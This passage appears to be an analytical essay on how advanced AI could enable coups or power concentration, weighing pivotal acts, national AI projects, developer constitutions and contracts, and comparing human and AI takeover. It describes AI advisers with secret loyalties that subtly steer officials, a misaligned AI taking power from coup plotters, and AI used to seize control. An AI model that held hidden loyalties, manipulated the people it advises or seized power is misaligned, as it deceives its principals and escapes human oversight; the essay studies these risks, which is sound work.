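A fictional example in the 80,000 Hours profile, also by Hadshar, shows another problem. A council of officials and laboratory executives runs "Project Fortress", so no single person is in charge. But a company called Apex supplies the council's AI advisers and security systems, which subtly favour Apex. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Adding legislators to the council would not have helped if they had all relied on the same AI advisers. They would need AI from a different developer, and a single national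 project might leave no other developer to supply it.

### Would an AI refuse its own developer?

If AI systems refused to help with a coup, it would matter less who was giving the orders. Forethought wants these systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, is a partial safeguard. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If people inside the company bypass its official processes for training and overseeing Claude, Claude should stop treating them as legitimate and withdraw its help. But it should not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist retraining, so plotters who controlled the training process could try to train the refusal away. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's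 mainline models and not some specialised ones.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), human agency is one of its five main values, and models should serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, subject to human oversight. These boundaries could stop a customer from using a model for a coup, but they offer less protection against OpenAI's own leaders, who could change them.

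Cotra therefore proposes that the law require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model differently, and a third party would check that the companies complied. Forethought suggests internal controls such as dividing the training process between teams and having several people review all the code.

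An AI that obeyed the law even when its developer told it not to would also refuse many pivotal acts. Melting other people's GPUs is illegal, so a laboratory that planned to do it would need an AI willing to break the law on its orders, which is almost exactly the disposition that makes a coup possible. A state can avoid some of this conflict because it can authorise some actions against foreign rivals while still forbidding its AI to help overthrow the constitution.

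### Can contracts restrain a government?

Forethought also hopes that contracts will hold governments to rules against coups, because governments "cannot unilaterally alter terms of service for AI systems they procure". A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has since tested this idea. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

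Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under more than one law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company had challenged the decision. The decision still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

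Forethought's claim is true in the narrow sense that a government can't rewrite a contract on its own. But it can reject a supplier's terms and penalise the supplier for insisting on them, which may deter other companies from asking for similar terms. The August ruling gives companies some protection, but not enough to make a contract a dependable check on a president.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This points to a conflict between safeguards. A developer that keeps some control over a model can enforce a ban on domestic surveillance, but it could also use that control to make the model serve its chief executive. An army that worries about secret loyalties has good reason to deny developers this control, but doing so removes one of the few outside limits on the army's own use of AI.

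If the government owned the only project, no independent supplier could insist on terms. Forethought therefore prefers public-private partnerships to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. It also wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the project, and authority to be divided among the officials who run it. A leader determined to seize power might remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought thinks this would be harder if other powerful people benefited from them.

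Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could reduce racing between developers, invest more in safety and protect its models better from theft. The more likely misaligned AI is to take over without a decisive lead, the more Forethought's exception supports pursuing one.

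## How do defenders of these plans answer the objection?

Most of the replies predate Forethought's April 2025 paper. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2022, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Seth Herd wrote in 2024, so they were answering a more general worry that too few people would hold too much power. Dario Amodei's 2026 essays explicitly address seizures of power.

### Someone has to do it

Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Because none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to do it. He agrees that a small group shouldn't decide how the future goes. He thinks it should use its AI to end the immediate danger, then leave the lasting decisions to some process that lets humanity's values keep developing. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and that the same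 is true of any government or company today.

He has several reasons for expecting the group to give up control. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, the group has no need to hurry. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they made their present opinions permanent. Anyone who can align an AGI well enough to end the danger has shown unusual competence and good sense, which he thinks tend to go with a willingness to give up control. The serious alignment researchers he knows of are all trying to avoid imposing their own views.

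But the researchers may not be in charge. A chief executive or head of state could take command of a system that other people had aligned. The danger also may not end on a particular day. Whoever commanded the machines that melt GPUs, for example, would decide when it was safe to stop them. If that person wanted to stay in power, they could always say, perhaps sincerely, that it was too early.

Soares relies mainly on the holder's character to ensure that the holder gives power back. A firmer guarantee would have to be in place before the act, while other people still had some bargaining power. A commenter on Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* imagines an AI guardian with a fixed term of office, after which people could choose a different system or none. Developers could similarly limit a human holder by training the AI to stop obeying them after a set date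 unless a legislature renewed their authority. Outsiders would have to check that training, and the holder would have to be unable to redo it, which is about as hard to ensure as the absence of a secret loyalty.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that the first group to build AGI doesn't have to shut down other projects by force. He agrees that AGI is dangerous and that, if the other projects keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

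Critch also thinks that just intending to carry out such an act does harm. Staff change jobs, so rivals would learn that the company was prepared to invade their property, and fear would make them race harder and take more risks. The company would also have to recruit people willing to do this to others. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the company's chief executive would have to wonder whether one of these recruits might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against him. Forethought has a similar concern about insiders.

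One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts don't expect institutions like the UN to be persuadable, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 give Critch some support, since they roughly match what he predicted. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and that policymakers are now unusually open to acting. But he also worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and a delay that long could be longer than Yudkowsky's window.

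Critch does want the world to change course, but through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware running rogue AI. Various states and companies would build different parts. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the plan needed a world dictatorship and sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because it was vaguer.

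Critch's version would be harder to turn into a coup if each state controlled the devices on its own territory. But a state that refused to take part could then keep building dangerous AI, and forcing it to join might require the same superiority that makes a coup possible.

### Would the ruler survive?

Joe Rogero argues that anyone who built a superintelligence to rule the world would most likely die along with everyone else. He makes his case in an imaginary dialogue about a technology magnate whose AI does whatever he wants. Told to make Mars habitable, an AI that took instructions literally might use up the Earth for materials. An AI that tried to follow his intentions would have to guess whether he would mind losing the redwoods, or whether he would rather fight the army than wait for permits. His wishes also conflict, he might give orders while drunk, and the AI can influence what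 he wants next.

Rogero thinks the magnate will probably end up dead or a puppet unless the AI cares about what the magnate would want on careful reflection. An AI like that would be almost completely aligned, and nobody knows how to build one. Rogero accepts that rule by a few people would be a serious problem if somebody did solve alignment, but he considers misalignment more urgent.

The argument that an AI would be too unreliable to use in a coup doesn't help much in defending a decisive-advantage plan. The plan works only if an AI will carry out an enormous, dangerous task without killing its owners, and an AI that reliable might also be reliable enough for a coup. A defender could say that the AI would be safe only for one narrow piece of engineering. That may be true if the task is to build a device for scanning brains, but it's less reassuring if the task is to disable other people's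 equipment against their will.

Rogero is also discussing a superintelligence that rules the world forever, while a coup in one country might need much less capable AI. Forethought points out that a coup could succeed before a deceptive AI turned on the coup's leader. Even if the AI did so later, the country would already have lost its government.

If Rogero is right about misalignment, there is even more reason to prevent coups. According to a comment in the online discussion of Forethought's paper, people attempting a coup have to trust their AI with the means of seizing power, and they can't easily get humans to supervise it because most humans would oppose the coup. This would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

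### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

A defender could accept that a plan makes a coup more likely and still support it because it prevents something worse. One participant in the same discussion went further and suggested that if human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and ended the competition that makes AI takeover likely, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity.

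Davidson doubts that a human takeover would be less bad than an AI takeover. He wrote *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* in January 2025, a few months before the paper on coups. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI for being honest and kind and can monitor it much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

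An AI or a person that seizes power is unlikely to be average. If an AI takes over, something has gone wrong in its training. AI values may also vary more than human values, so the worst AIs could be terrible even if most were good. Davidson makes only a moderate allowance for this, because developers might have given the AI decent values and failed only to make it accept human control. People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average. Some are sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

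He also gives two reasons for doubt. A completely secure ruler with unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. And developers may come to train AI mostly on tasks like programming, where success is rewarded automatically. This could produce AI that is driven to finish projects but doesn't care much about people.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, developed this last point in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. He thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because that difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. He expected developers to rely much more on training that rewards results, as OpenAI had with its o1 model. They have since done so, which weakens any argument based on how pleasant the models of early 2025 were.

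Another commenter argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Someone else replied that rulers have always needed other people, but a dictator who could replace them with more agreeable machines might do so. The first commenter answered that things can still improve under a terrible ruler as long as people survive. But if AI makes the regime permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears, there may be little chance of improvement.

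Whether a plan is worthwhile can depend on how bad human takeover is compared with AI takeover. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan would cut the chance of AI takeover from 30% to 20% but raise the chance of human takeover from 10% to 25%. If AI takeover counts as a loss of 1 and human takeover as a loss of *h*, the expected loss is 0.30 + 0.10*h* without the plan and 0.20 + 0.25*h* with it. The plan is therefore worthwhile only if human takeover is less than two-thirds as bad as AI takeover. If it is a tenth as bad, the plan reduces the expected loss from 0.31 to 0.225, but if the two are equally bad, the plan increases it from 0.40 to 0.45.

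The threshold also depends heavily on the probabilities. If coup attempts made AI takeover easier, and the plan therefore cut that risk only to 25%, human takeover would have to be less than a third as bad as AI takeover for the plan to be worthwhile. If safeguards kept the chance of human takeover down to 15%, the plan would be worthwhile even if human takeover were almost twice as bad. So with good enough safeguards, a defender wouldn't need to show that a human dictator is better than an AI one. But nobody knows the probabilities, and the plan would also have to beat any alternative that reduced both risks.

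### Would the alternative be worse?

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd argues that power could end up in the worst hands if nobody carries out a pivotal act. He assumes that developers learn to build AGI that follows orders. In his scenario, more and more people then acquire systems that can hide, improve themselves and develop new weapons. Whoever attacks first will probably win, and decent people will be slower to risk mass destruction, so the winner is likely to be someone vicious. If Herd is right, spreading AI widely only postpones a human takeover and makes the eventual ruler worse.

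Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will see this coming, declare a worldwide moratorium and enforce it with as little force as possible. But he thinks a pivotal act could be bloody or lead to nuclear war if AI progress is fairly gradual, and he concedes in the comments that the worst person might be the one to carry it out. His argument doesn't require a single leader. He thinks a handful of governments with AGI could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely, and might impose a moratorium together. Each could then monitor the others' systems, which wouldn't be possible with only one project.

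Aschenbrenner is more worried about a Chinese lead than about abuses of power in America, which he expects existing institutions to prevent. In *Situational Awareness*, he points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to. The country relies on those institutions and a single chain of command to prevent this, rather than giving private companies their own nuclear weapons. The special governance structures of AI laboratories, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also expects allies who join the American project to provide some checks.

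But a chain of command is a safeguard partly because the people in it can refuse illegal orders, as Aschenbrenner expects generals to do. He warns that robot soldiers would free a dictator from this constraint, but doesn't explain why they wouldn't free a president from it too. He does admit that "scarcely any attention" has gone into working out the project's checks and balances.

Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes passages from Amodei's January 2026 essay in which he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, even for democracies. Amodei finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons and AI strategic decision-making, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. His main worry is the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. He ranks AI companies fourth, which Mowshowitz finds curious. Axios' *Behind the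 Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a risk.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power" and proposes safeguards. A court or legal review panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons, or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He would ban their domestic use and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI as capable as the government's. In his view, neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI.

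These proposals answer the objection better than Aschenbrenner does, but they aren't equally strong. Banning autonomous weapons at home would restrain a government that obeys the law, but someone staging a coup could ignore the ban and use weapons built for foreign wars. An off switch could stop the weapons, provided the judges could verify that it worked.

Amodei still wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. Its members would have to adopt similar safeguards but would keep full authority over their own affairs. If the member with the best AI abandoned the safeguards, it isn't clear what the others could do about it.

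Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether an American lead would protect democracy. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The few people who controlled the superintelligence would then also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in that state, which would make a successful coup far more likely. Forethought's paper doesn't spell out this step from foreign to domestic power. A race would increase the danger because developers would work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

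Katzke and Futerman also think a race could provoke an attack on the American project or lead its developers to lose control of their AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

A state might still decide to race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race. The example leaves out coups. Suppose the United States considers a coup just as bad. It should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that a superintelligence under its control would lead to one.

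Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep, so the main task is to verify compliance. The risk of a coup is one reason to think a country would gain less from breaking out of a treaty than Aschenbrenner expects.

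Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, but the risk of a coup might not make winning the race less valuable to the country's leader. A president or project director who expected to control the superintelligence could gain enormously from a coup that was a disaster for everyone else, and might want to race for that reason.
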